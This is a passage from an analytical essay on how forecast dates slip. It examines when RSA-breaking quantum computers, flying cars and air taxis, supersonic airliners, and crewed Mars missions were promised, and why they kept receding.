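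IBM's three successes were all counts of physical qubits, which a company can largely schedule. The misses include every promise of a useful machine that has fallen due. Microsoft had bet on an exotic type of qubit that should resist noise by itself, and in 2021 a team it backed retracted a prominent paper offering evidence for the underlying particle. That was a gamble on insight, to use Armstrong and Sotala's word. IBM's later miss is harder to call a failure. The company changed course, and the main chip it introduced in 2025 had 120 qubits with lower error rates. Given the formula above, this was probably the right decision. (Companies also sold noisy machines and more specialised devices called annealers throughout this period, but neither met the strict goal.)

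PsiQuantum's target date slipped by about two years over three years, a rate of roughly 0.67 years per year. In 2024 the target was three years away. If it had kept slipping at that rate, the wait would have been nine years, until 2033.

### Did the experts' horizon shrink?

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has surveyed quantum specialists regularly since 2019. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, who run the survey, ask how likely it is that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in a day will exist within various periods. Respondents choose bands of probability, so the averages are ranges. The average probability of such a computer existing within ten years was 19 to 34 per cent in the 2024 survey and 28 to 49 per cent in the 2025 survey.

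The ten-year figure rose between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, whereas it would have stayed the same if the machine had remained equally far away. Assuming a constant yearly chance of success gives a rough estimate of the change. The middle of the 2024 range, 26.5 per cent, corresponds to a yearly chance of about 3 per cent and an even chance of success within 22 or 23 years, by about 2047. The middle of the 2025 range, 38.5 per cent, gives an even chance within 14 years, by about 2039, which is seven or eight years earlier than the 2024 estimate.

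The experts almost certainly don't believe that the yearly chance is constant, and the panel has only a few dozen members, who aren't always the same people. A longer comparison is also less encouraging. In 2015 Mosca himself estimated an even chance by 2031, 16 years ahead. The panel's date of 2039 is eight years later, a slip of eight years in ten, or a slippage rate of 0.8, although this compares one man's estimate with a panel's. The horizon does seem to have shrunk, but only a little over the decade, and much of the change is recent.

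### The target moves closer

While engineers tried to build larger machines, theorists reduced the size of the machine needed. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under one million, with a running time of less than a week. Both papers assumed the same hardware: a flat grid of qubits connected only to their neighbours, an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a correction cycle of one microsecond. The estimate had therefore halved about every 17 months without assuming any improvement in hardware.

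Part of the reduction in qubits came from running the machine for longer. The 2019 design used 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's later design needs at most a million qubits for a week, or 168 million qubit-hours. Both of his figures are upper limits, so the true total is somewhat lower, but the number of qubits still fell much more than the number of qubit-hours. This is a great improvement for a code-breaker, who can wait a week but may not be able to afford 20 million qubits.

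Gidney's estimate also requires a logical error rate of around 10⁻¹⁵. A week contains about 6 × 10¹¹ one-microsecond cycles, and the algorithm needs a little over 1,000 logical qubits, so there are some 6 × 10¹⁴ opportunities for a fatal error. With p/p_th at 0.1, the surface code suppresses errors by that factor at distance 29, which takes 1,681 physical qubits per logical qubit. A thousand logical qubits of that size would exceed Gidney's total. He gets below it partly by packing idle logical qubits more densely.

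Several groups went further in 2026 by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits are needed with codes that store many logical qubits together. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar codes to atoms that lasers can move during the calculation. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) relies on superconducting cat qubits, which suffer mostly from one of the two basic kinds of error.

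| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Each qubit connected to ten others |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 (fast) | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond cycle |
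| Cain and colleagues, 2026 (small) | 11,000 to 14,000 | Roughly three years or more | The same |
| Londe, 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Qubits that almost never flip between 0 and 1 |

The figures in the second column rest on different assumptions, so they don't form a single falling curve. Londe assumes about a century between flips, and the count rises to about 45,000 if they come about once an hour. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, point out that nobody has demonstrated the connections Webster's design needs in superconducting hardware. They think a larger, simpler machine may well be easier to build. Even the simpler design is idealised, since Gidney's grid contains no defective qubits, as Ivezic (2026) objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*.

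Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and uses much shorter keys than RSA, in minutes. That is nearly a twentyfold reduction in qubits from earlier estimates. They withheld the circuits because they thought the details had become dangerous, and instead published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. If other researchers also withhold their circuits, outsiders will find it harder to tell how fast the hardware requirements are falling.

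The gap remains large. Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Physicists had trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but had not yet computed with them.

### The position at the end of 2026

In October 2026 Quantinuum announced "just five errors in a million operations" on its 98-qubit ion-trap computer, Helios. The operations were not steps in a calculation. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, describe storing one logical qubit in 73 physical ones and checking it for errors 20 times. They did this 29,000 times and lost the stored value in three. Counting the preparation of the qubit as half a round gives

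3 / (29,000 × 20.5) ≈ 5 errors per million rounds.

The estimate is based on only three failures, so its uncertainty range is about 3 to 9 per million. Logical gates, which perform the computation, had a measured rate of about 70 errors per million, using a smaller code.

The more important result may be how quickly errors fell as the code grew. Each step in distance, from 3 to 5 to 7, reduced them about twelvefold on average. In Google's 2024 surface-code experiment, each step only roughly halved them, and Google calculated that a logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million would need 1,457 physical qubits. The next size of Quantinuum's code should achieve a lower error rate with 121, but Helios is too small to hold it. Only two steps have been demonstrated so far, but if the twelvefold reduction continued for nine more, a logical qubit would reach the 10⁻¹⁵ error rate needed to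 break RSA-2048 with 937 physical qubits.

Speed is another difficulty. According to Babbush and colleagues, ion traps and neutral atoms run about a hundred to a thousand times slower than superconducting circuits. At those speeds, Gidney's week-long computation would take about two to nineteen years.

Progress within the year was still fast. In September, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and Benhemou, 2026) had reported about 46 errors per million on the same machine, roughly ten times the October rate. Some of the improvement probably came from using more hardware per logical qubit, since the September code held two logical qubits in 20 data qubits and the October code held one in 37.

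In November IBM and the University of Chicago reported a calculation on 70 encoded qubits. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) gives 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, the operations that make a circuit hard for ordinary computers to simulate. Encoding reduced the error rate to about a tenth of the physical rate. The researchers drew random samples from a circuit's possible outputs. This task has no practical use, but they could check how faithful their samples were, and they considered the task out of reach for classical methods.

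The claimed advantage did not last long. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that eight graphics processors produced better samples for two such experiments in comparable or shorter time. One of the two, a 70-qubit circuit, appears to be the IBM and Chicago experiment. The checks that make the output verifiable also make it easier to imitate, because they restrict where T gates can go, and gates late in the circuit add little to the work of classical simulation. The tenfold reduction in errors still stands, but Shor's algorithm would require a reduction by a factor of many billions.

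Another claim from the autumn concerns plain random circuits, without such checks. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage over ordinary computers, again on a task with no practical use. The experiment used 61 qubits of an IBM processor that customers can reach through the cloud.

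The US defence research agency DARPA is running a stricter test of usefulness. In 2024 it began a programme to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost (Gibson, 2026, *IBM a step closer to building a fault-tolerant quantum computer*). The programme fixes both the date and the definition, and the companies do not assess their own work. Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq entered the final stage in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). According to IBM (2026), independent experts test its hardware and designs at this stage. Admission suggests that DARPA found the plans credible, but the testing has only begun.

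Companies building quantum computers have given earlier dates. IonQ's 2025 roadmap scheduled a machine with about 1,600 logical qubits for 2028. IBM and Quantinuum have both promised a fault-tolerant computer in 2029, the target year Google set in 2021.

### The sceptics

Some physicists and mathematicians think a useful quantum computer can never be built, in which case any predicted date is wrong. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that a useful machine would need at least 1,000 qubits, and that the state of 1,000 qubits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, continuous parameters. He wrote that no one could ever control so many. He also observed that experts had been making similar predictions for two decades, with the most optimistic putting a useful machine five to ten years away.

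The usual reply to Dyakonov is that nobody has to control the parameters individually. A thousand ordinary coins also have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and a person can toss them without setting those probabilities one by one. Similarly, a quantum computer's operator acts on only one or two qubits at a time. Dyakonov's worry about small inaccuracies in continuous quantities is more serious, but error correction handles these too, because its check measurements turn a slight drift into either no error or a definite error that the machine can undo. His argument from the number of parameters therefore looks weak, but his remark about the predictions was accurate.

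Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has a better objection, because experiments can test it. He argues that errors in entangled qubits will be correlated, affecting many qubits at once, and that small noisy devices are too weak computationally to produce the high-quality logical qubits that larger machines need. The recent results count against him. Errors fell as the codes grew, on two different kinds of hardware, and Lavasani and colleagues found correlations only between checks in the same or neighbouring rounds. But Google's 2024 experiments also found rare bursts of correlated errors, about one an hour. A week-long calculation would encounter more than a hundred, so engineers will have to remove the bursts or design around them.

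The threshold theorem proves that error correction works if the noise meets certain conditions. The philosopher Amit Hagar doubts that noise in a real device has to meet them. Theorists have since extended the theorem to some kinds of correlated noise, which partly answers his objection. The experiments answer it for machines of about a hundred qubits, but the question is still open for machines with a million.

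### Still ten years away?

Shvachko's phrase implies a slippage rate of 1 for more than 25 years. It is still a tolerable summary of opinion about code-breaking machines. The 2025 survey implies an even chance of one within about 14 years, DARPA is asking about a seven-year horizon, and William Oliver of MIT told Scientific American that larger-scale machines might be about 20 years off.

The pattern of receding dates no longer describes the work very well. In 2019 the best estimate called for 20 million physical qubits, and nobody had yet preserved a logical qubit through repeated rounds of full error correction. By the end of 2026 the estimate under the same assumptions was below one million, and logical qubits had become far more reliable than the physical qubits they were made from. IBM set out plans in 2025 for a machine in 2029 and has kept to that date, so its horizon is now about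 three years and its slippage rate so far is zero. But that machine would not meet the code-breaking goal, because IBM plans about 200 logical qubits for it and Gidney's method needs more than 1,000.

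## Flying cars and supersonic mass travel

Engineers built flying cars and supersonic airliners decades ago, whereas nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048. US regulators certified a flying car in 1956, and from 1976 passengers could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. Neither technology came into mass use, so the strict goals here are a flying car that an ordinary household can own and use for everyday trips, and supersonic flights at fares that ordinary passengers will pay.

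### Cars with wings

"Mark my word: a combination airplane and motorcar is coming," Henry Ford said in 1940, but he gave no year. He knew some of the difficulties, having abandoned his own small personal aeroplane after its test pilot died in a crash in 1928.

Moulton Taylor, an engineer in Washington State, came closest to what Ford had in mind. His Aerocar was a small car that towed its wings and tail as a trailer. At an airfield, the driver bolted them on and took off. The Civil Aeronautics Administration certified it in 1956, and the manufacturer Ling-Temco-Vought agreed to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers. He found about half that many, and only six Aerocars were built. A car needs a heavy body to survive collisions and an aircraft needs a light one, so the Aerocar was not an especially good car or aircraft. Its owner also needed a pilot's licence and a runway at both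 ends of the trip.

Paul Moller, a Californian engineer, began building vertical take-off craft, which need no runway, in the 1960s. For decades he told reporters and investors that his four-seat Skycar was a few years from sale. In February 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued him and his company for fraud. It alleged that they had raised about $5.1 million from more than 500 investors through unregistered share sales, with misleading claims about a coming stock-market listing and the Skycar's prospects. According to the complaint, after some forty years of work the prototype could hover about fifteen feet above the ground. Moller settled without admitting the allegations and paid a $50,000 penalty. The case shows that a developer can keep raising money for a long time while the promised date recedes, though it does not settle whether Moller believed his own dates.

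Terrafugia, which MIT graduates founded in 2006, went back to wings and runways. Its two-seat Transition, with wings that folded for the road, first flew in March 2009, and the company then expected to deliver the first one in 2011. In 2018, under a new Chinese owner, it expected to start deliveries in 2019. The date had moved eight years in nine, a slippage rate of 0.89, with one year still to go. The formula for a constant rate gives

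1 / (1 − 8/9) = 9 years,

or delivery in 2027. In January 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a version that could fly but not drive. Terrafugia laid off most of its American staff soon afterwards.

### The price of hovering

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. It can push a lot of air slowly or a little air fast. Both give the same lift, but the fast stream takes more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. For an aircraft of weight T hovering on rotors with a total area A, in air of density ρ, the least possible power is

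P = T × √(T / (2ρA)).

The power needed per kilogram therefore rises with the square root of the weight that each square metre of rotor carries. The results below are for a 2,000-kilogram aircraft at sea level.

| Total rotor area | Least power to hover | Speed of the air below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m² (one large helicopter rotor) | 176 kW | 64 km/h |
| 40 m² (several big propellers) | 278 kW | 102 km/h |
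| 4 m² (small fans) | 878 kW | 322 km/h |

Real rotors need about 40 per cent more power to hover than the theoretical minimum. Helicopters have long blades to reduce the power they need, but a vehicle that fits into a garage cannot have them. Small fans are also very noisy, and a machine with a 322 km/h downdraught could not land safely near people.

Batteries make hovering harder still. A good battery pack holds about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, and jet fuel holds nearly 12,000. Combustion engines waste most of the fuel's energy, so the practical gap is nearer 15 to 1. Unlike a fuel tank, though, a battery doesn't get lighter as it empties. If the aircraft in the middle row carried 600 kilograms of batteries, it would have 150 kilowatt-hours of energy. With real rotors it needs about 400 kilowatts to hover, so the batteries would run flat in about 23 minutes, with no reserve.

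Wings avoid much of this problem. At 200 km/h, a 2,000-kilogram aircraft whose lift is 12 times its drag needs only about 91 kilowatts before propeller losses, a third of the minimum for hovering. Most electric air taxi designs therefore hover for a minute or two and then switch to flying on their wings. This switch, known as transition, is difficult for pilots and engineers. Archer, one of the two leading American companies, had still not completed it with a pilot on board in November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026). The Chinese company EHang avoids transition by leaving out the wings, which limits the range of its two-seat EH216-S to about 30 kilometres.

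### Air taxis and their opening dates

In 2017 Uber's air-taxi division, Elevate, promised test flights in 2020 and paid flights in 2023. Investors put billions of dollars into companies with similar plans. Air taxis are a weaker version of the flying car, since the passenger neither owns nor pilots the aircraft and has to travel to a landing pad.

| Company | Year of promise | Start of service promised | First paid public service |
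|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Elevate | 2017 | 2023 | None; sold to Joby in December 2020 |
| Joby | 2021 | 2024 | Not yet; now due in 2027 |
| Archer | 2021 | 2024 | Not yet; now due in 2027 |
| Lilium | 2019 | 2025 | None; insolvent in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| Volocopter | 2021 | 2024, for the Paris Olympics | None before its insolvency in December 2024 |
| EHang | 2017 | July 2017, in Dubai | Still awaiting approval in August 2026 |

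In February 2017 Dubai's transport authority, not EHang, announced that air taxis would start that July. The city now plans to start with Joby. Christou (2026), in *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*, reported that the service would begin with two aircraft, and EconoTimes' *Dubai Sets Provisional Q2 2027 Target for Air-Taxi Service* (2026) reported that the target had been provisionally narrowed to the second quarter. Between February 2017 and November 2026 the opening date therefore moved back by almost ten years. The aircraft, the company and most of the technology changed in that time, but the planned opening was about half a year away at both dates.

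Joby's date has slipped more slowly. Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End* reported earlier in 2026 that the company had "a finite amount of work" to do before the flight tests that count towards certification. By November, the start had moved to 2027 (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, 2026). The promised date moved back three years between 2021 and 2026, or 0.6 years per year. If that rate holds, with one year left, service would start in 2029. That estimate may well be too pessimistic, as the same calculation was for the Webb telescope. Joby has made piloted flights in Dubai since June 2025, and a director of the company that built the landing sites says Joby has entered the fifth stage of FAA certification, which is the last (Browning, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, 2026).

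Archer is further behind. EconoTimes' *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval* (2026) reports that the company has an FAA certificate for piloted flights in Los Angeles and lost $274.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO* (2026) reports that Archer's chief executive hopes a military drone business Archer bought will cover much of the cost of bringing the air taxi to market.

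EHang has had every certificate it needs since March 2025, when its joint venture in the city of Hefei received permission to operate. Yet 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026) found in August that the flights there were sightseeing loops for invited guests, with no tickets on sale. A light aircraft with a human pilot had crashed in China in late June. EHang had nothing to do with it, but 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, reports that regulators became more cautious, that final approval for Hefei slipped, and that the company withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year. 财新网's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) describes the same caution across the whole industry. (The flight counts are hard to reconcile. 大皖新闻 gives just over 3,000 for Hefei and Guangzhou together, while 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, gives more than 5,000 for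 Hefei alone a month later.)

Even a service that started on schedule would be small. Browning gives the capacity of Dubai's second landing site as 21,000 landings and 84,000 passengers a year, or about 58 landings and 230 passengers a day. Five full city buses hold about that many people. The flight to the airport should take under ten minutes, compared with about 35 by road, but passengers will use some of the time saved to get to the pad. A pilot also takes up a seat and draws a salary, which is why EHang wants to fly without one.

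### The supersonic airliner

In November 1962 the British and French governments agreed to build Concorde together. The makers expected to sell about 350, and airlines took out options on roughly a hundred. President Kennedy announced an American competitor in 1963. Boeing won the contract with a larger and faster design, and officials forecast sales of about 500 of the American planes by 1990.

Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic transport in March 1971, before anyone had finished a prototype. By then the government had spent about $1 billion. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, and most other airlines followed. Of the 20 Concordes built, 14 entered service, all with British Airways and Air France. Those 14 were 4 per cent of the expected sales.

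Concorde carried its first paying passengers in 1976 and halved the journey time between New York and London, as National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) recounts. The two airlines that flew it retired it in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people. NASA had begun work in 1990 with Boeing and others on a 300-passenger airliner meant to fly at 2.4 times the speed of sound, with fares no more than about 20 per cent above ordinary ones. Boeing concluded that it would not be able to sell such an aircraft for many years and cut back its work, and NASA ended the programme in 1999.

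### Drag, fuel and noise

Near the speed of sound, an aircraft starts to compress the air ahead of it into shock waves, and the energy that goes into those waves adds to its drag. Concorde's ratio of lift to drag was about 7 at cruising speed, while a Boeing 747's is about 17. To keep 100 tonnes in the air, Concorde's engines therefore had to push with a force equal to the weight of about 14 tonnes, and a 747's with about 6. Concorde's engines were very efficient at high speed, which made up for some of the difference, but its narrow body held only about 100 seats. It burned nearly 80 tonnes of fuel between London and New York, or 0.8 tonnes a seat. A later 747 with 400 seats burned about 65 tonnes, or 0.16 tonnes a seat, so Concorde used about five times as much fuel per seat.

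The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic ones. Better engines and lighter materials reduce fuel use in both kinds of aircraft, so they don't close the gap.

People on the ground hear a supersonic aircraft's shock waves as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, in a strip that can be 50 miles wide. In 1964 the FAA sent military jets over Oklahoma City to make 1,253 booms in six months. The booms came in daytime and residents knew about the test, but by the end about a quarter of those interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over US land.

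### How the wide-body won

Boeing expected the supersonic transport to take over long-distance passenger travel. It put the 747's cockpit on an upper deck so that the nose could open for freight, because it thought most 747s would eventually carry cargo. Time's *THE FUTURISTS* (1966) reported that forecasters expected planes for 1,000 passengers flying just below the speed of sound to be "old hat" by 2000, when travellers would cross the world by rocket in 40 minutes.

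The 747 entered service in January 1970, six years before Concorde, and Boeing built 1,574 of them. Wide cabins and large, efficient engines spread the cost of each flight over several hundred people. Airlines competed on price, particularly after the United States deregulated fares in 1978, and the real cost of flying a mile in America roughly halved over the next thirty years. Subsonic wide-bodies substituted for supersonic airliners by meeting the need for long-distance travel, though at lower speeds.

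In 1997 a return ticket on Concorde between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. Compared with the cheapest flight, Concorde saved seven or eight hours for at least $7,700 extra, or about $1,000 an hour. Most of Concorde's passengers would otherwise have flown first class, so they paid much less for each hour saved.

### Boom's dates and NASA's quiet jet

Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, has led the latest attempt at supersonic passenger travel. In 2016 it planned to fly a small test jet, the XB-1, in 2017 and to have an airliner in service in 2023. The XB-1 first flew in March 2024 and broke the sound barrier in January 2025. By 2021, when United Airlines agreed to buy 15 of the airliners, called Overture, Boom had moved the start of passenger service to 2029. The date had slipped six years in five, or 1.2 years per year. Boom then kept the 2029 date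 for several years, even though Rolls-Royce pulled out of the engine work in 2022 and Boom decided to develop its own engine.

United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that Boom's Overture airliner is "not going to happen in '29," according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). He gave no new date. Boom first ran the prototype core of its engine only in November, Ryan (2026) reported in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*. The same core is meant for power stations, and Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) describes growing doubts about the airliner as Boom turns to that market. Turbine sales may fund Overture, or they may prove a better business than the airliner.

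The US government has started trying to change the law in Boom's favour. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban within 180 days and replace it with noise limits. That deadline passed in December 2025. The following June, Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reported that the ban was still in place and that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to push the FAA to end it.

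One way to fly at supersonic speed over land without disturbing people is to fly high and only a little faster than sound, so that the warmer air below bends the shock waves back up before they reach the ground. Boom wants to do this, and BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that Boom's XB-1 has achieved the effect, called Mach cutoff. This approach limits the aircraft to about 1.3 times the speed of sound, roughly 50% faster than an ordinary airliner.

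NASA's experimental X-59 has a long, thin nose and a body shaped to keep its shock waves from merging into a boom. NASA is aiming for a thump of about 75 decibels on the scale it uses for perceived loudness, against about 105 for Concorde. Each drop of ten decibels sounds about half as loud, so the thump should seem about an eighth as loud as Concorde's boom. NASA planned the first flight for 2021, but it took place in October 2025. By September 2026 the aircraft had made 25 flights and was moving on to noise measurements, according to AirPro News' *NASA X-59 Completes 25th Flight, Enters Acoustic Validation* (2026). NASA then wants to fly it over American towns and ask residents what they heard, but the president's deadline for repealing the ban came well before those surveys could show what noise people will tolerate.

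### Physics, cost, regulation or demand?

Both machines were physically possible. The Aerocar drove and flew, and Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. With the artificial heart, by contrast, nobody knew how to stop blood from clotting. Still, drag and the power needed to hover set a minimum running cost for such aircraft, which engineering can lower only slowly. They also limit the range of battery aircraft, though this was not a problem for Taylor or Moller, whose machines burned petrol.

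The timing of the cancellations suggests that cost was the main obstacle to supersonic travel. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options about three months before the overland ban took effect and nine months before the oil embargo. This order of events is not decisive, because the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970 and the airlines could foresee both noise rules and rising costs. But the Atlantic was open to Concorde throughout, apart from a long dispute over landing in New York. Although it was among the richest air routes in the world, it never supported more than a handful of the aircraft.

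The Soviet Union provides another test of the regulatory explanation. Its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, flew passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, entirely over land. The government allowed the sonic booms and did not need the flights to make a profit, yet Aeroflot withdrew the aircraft in 1978 after 55 passenger flights. American regulation cannot explain that withdrawal, but this was hardly a fair trial of supersonic travel, because the Tu-144 was unreliable and burned a great deal of fuel.

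Some economists still give the ban much of the blame. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued in a 2016 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, that because the ban limited speed rather than noise, companies had no reason to develop quieter aircraft. That seems right, but it explains the lack of a successor to Concorde better than it explains Concorde's poor sales.

The evidence that regulation is what delays air taxis is mixed. In Hefei, the aircraft has its certificates, and EHang says the regulator is the remaining obstacle. Dubai's authorities have certified the landing sites and, according to Browning, are willing to start before American certification is complete, but they are still waiting for the aircraft. Archer's unfinished transition flights are an engineering delay, though the FAA added to the work in 2022 by changing the category under which it would certify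 such aircraft.

Demand is the hardest of the four to test, because it depends on the price. Some evidence comes from New York Airways, which ran scheduled helicopter flights between Manhattan and the city's airports from the 1950s, much like the service Joby plans to sell. It lost its federal subsidy in the 1960s. In 1977 an accident on the roof of the Pan Am building killed five people, and the airline closed two years later. Enough people wanted to skip the traffic to fill some helicopters, but not at a price that covered the cost. Electric aircraft should be quieter and cheaper to maintain, and flights in Dubai may show whether that is enough.

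### Hall's argument

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who learned to fly while investigating the question, rejects most of this account in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He argues that society stopped flying cars, which he thinks were feasible decades ago. He points to the autogyros of the 1930s, small aircraft with unpowered rotors, one of which landed in central Washington and drove off along the street.

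Hall notes that the energy available to Americans grew by about 7 per cent a year for generations, counting population growth and better efficiency, until energy use per person levelled off in the 1970s. He went through the predictions of mid-century science fiction and found that those needing little energy, such as pocket computers, had largely come true, while those needing a lot had not. He blames a cultural hostility to energy, and to nuclear power in particular. He also attributes much of the collapse in American small-aircraft production, from nearly 18,000 deliveries in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, to lawsuits and regulation.

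The pattern in the predictions fits supersonic travel well, but it explains the missing flying car less convincingly. A small Cessna covers about 15 miles on a US gallon of fuel, about the same as a large American car in the 1970s, so a family that could afford to run the car could have afforded the fuel for the plane. Vertical take-off needs far more power, but only briefly. Energy use may also have levelled off because oil became expensive and because the new things people wanted, such as computers, needed little energy. In that case, flat energy use was partly a result of the changes Hall describes, not their cause.

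In 1994, Congress freed manufacturers from most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Deliveries recovered to around 3,000 a year in the following decade but never came near the level of 1978. The recovery suggests that liability had done real harm, but training remained expensive and bad weather still kept amateur pilots on the ground.

Safety is another difficulty for Hall. Private flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At 150 miles an hour, that is between six and seven per 100 million miles. American cars have a little over one fatal crash in the same distance. A regulator who let millions of commuters fly at that accident rate would have had to accept several times as many deaths per mile as on the roads. Automatic flight may eventually remove that objection. EHang reports nearly 100,000 flights of its pilotless aircraft without a serious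 accident, but most were short and few resembled a commute.

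## Crewed missions to Mars

Strictly defined, the goal is to land people on Mars and bring them home alive. Unlike flying cars and supersonic airliners, which have flown, crewed Mars missions have hardly progressed beyond studies, and no astronaut has gone much farther than the Moon. *Humans to Mars* (Portree, 2001) counted more than 1,000 such studies, from inside and outside NASA, between about 1950 and 2000.

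### The official dates

Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who later led work on the Saturn V Moon rocket, drew up the first detailed plan for a crewed mission to Mars in the late 1940s. It called for ten ships, 70 people and 950 launches to put the parts into orbit. In 1954 he wrote in Collier's magazine that it would be "a century or more" before anyone was ready to go.

By 1969 von Braun had changed his mind. On 4 August, two weeks after the first Moon landing, he told President Nixon's Space Task Group that NASA could land a crew on Mars in 1982. According to Portree, NASA then offered a choice of first expeditions in 1981, 1983 or 1986, or with no set date, depending on the budget. The group recommended only that Americans go before the end of the century.

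| Year stated | Plan | Date for a crew at Mars | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Von Braun, in Collier's | 2054 or later | 100 or more |
| August 1969 | NASA, to the Space Task Group | 1982 | 13 |
| September 1969 | Space Task Group | By 2000 | 31 |
| 1990 | President George H. W. Bush | By 2019 | 29 |
| 1991 | Synthesis Group, advising NASA | 2014 | 23 |
| 1993 | Robert Zubrin (private) | 2003 (launch) | 10 |
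| 2004 | President George W. Bush | After a return to the Moon by 2020 | No date |
| 2010 | President Obama | Mid-2030s, orbit only | About 25 |
| 2015 | NASA's "Journey to Mars" | 2030s | 15 to 24 |
| 2015 | Planetary Society (private) | Orbit 2033, landing 2039 | 18 and 24 |
| July 2026 | NASA's administrator | 2038 to 2043 | 12 to 17 |

Zubrin (1993) wanted crews to make their return fuel on Mars, which would greatly reduce what they had to carry. According to *Manned Mars Mission Plan*, the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, thought its plan would fit within NASA's existing budget. The last row comes from iXBT.com's *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе* (2026), which reports that NASA's head expected a Mars mission 10 to 15 years after a Moon landing in 2028.

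Between 1969 and 2026 NASA's date moved 56 to 61 years in 57, a slippage rate of 0.98 to 1.07. At the lower rate the formula gives

12 / (1 − 56/57) = 684 years,

and at the higher rate the landing never happens. All this really shows is that NASA's horizon is about as long as it was in 1969. Measuring from President Bush's 1990 promise gives a rate of about 0.6 and a landing in the early 2060s, because his horizon was so long to begin with. Even Portree, after writing up fifty years of unbuilt ships, hoped in 2000 to update the book in 15 or 20 years with an account of the first landing.

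### Musk's dates

Elon Musk founded SpaceX after deciding that launch costs were the main obstacle to reaching Mars. In 2009 he said he would try to put an astronaut there by 2020 or 2025, according to mceglowski's *Musk on Mars*. Many of his later dates were best cases. In 2011 he gave a best case of ten years, which Mashable's *Here's everything Elon Musk promised in 2025* (2025) lists as a promise, and a worst case of 15 to 20. In December 2020 he said it would take about six years, or four "if we get lucky", according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk is Highly Confident SpaceX Will Land Humans on Mars*.

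Musk's less guarded 2017 plan had two crewed ships leaving in 2024. flyingpenguin's *Elon Musk in 2016 Pitched He’d Colonize Mars by 2022* quotes him assuring the audience that the schedule was "not a typo". The table adds dates reported by Gizmodo's *Humans on Mars by 2024*, Michigan Public (2022) and BroBible.

| Year stated | Date for a crew | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2021 | 10 |
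| 2014 | 2024 to 2026 | 10 to 12 |
| June 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
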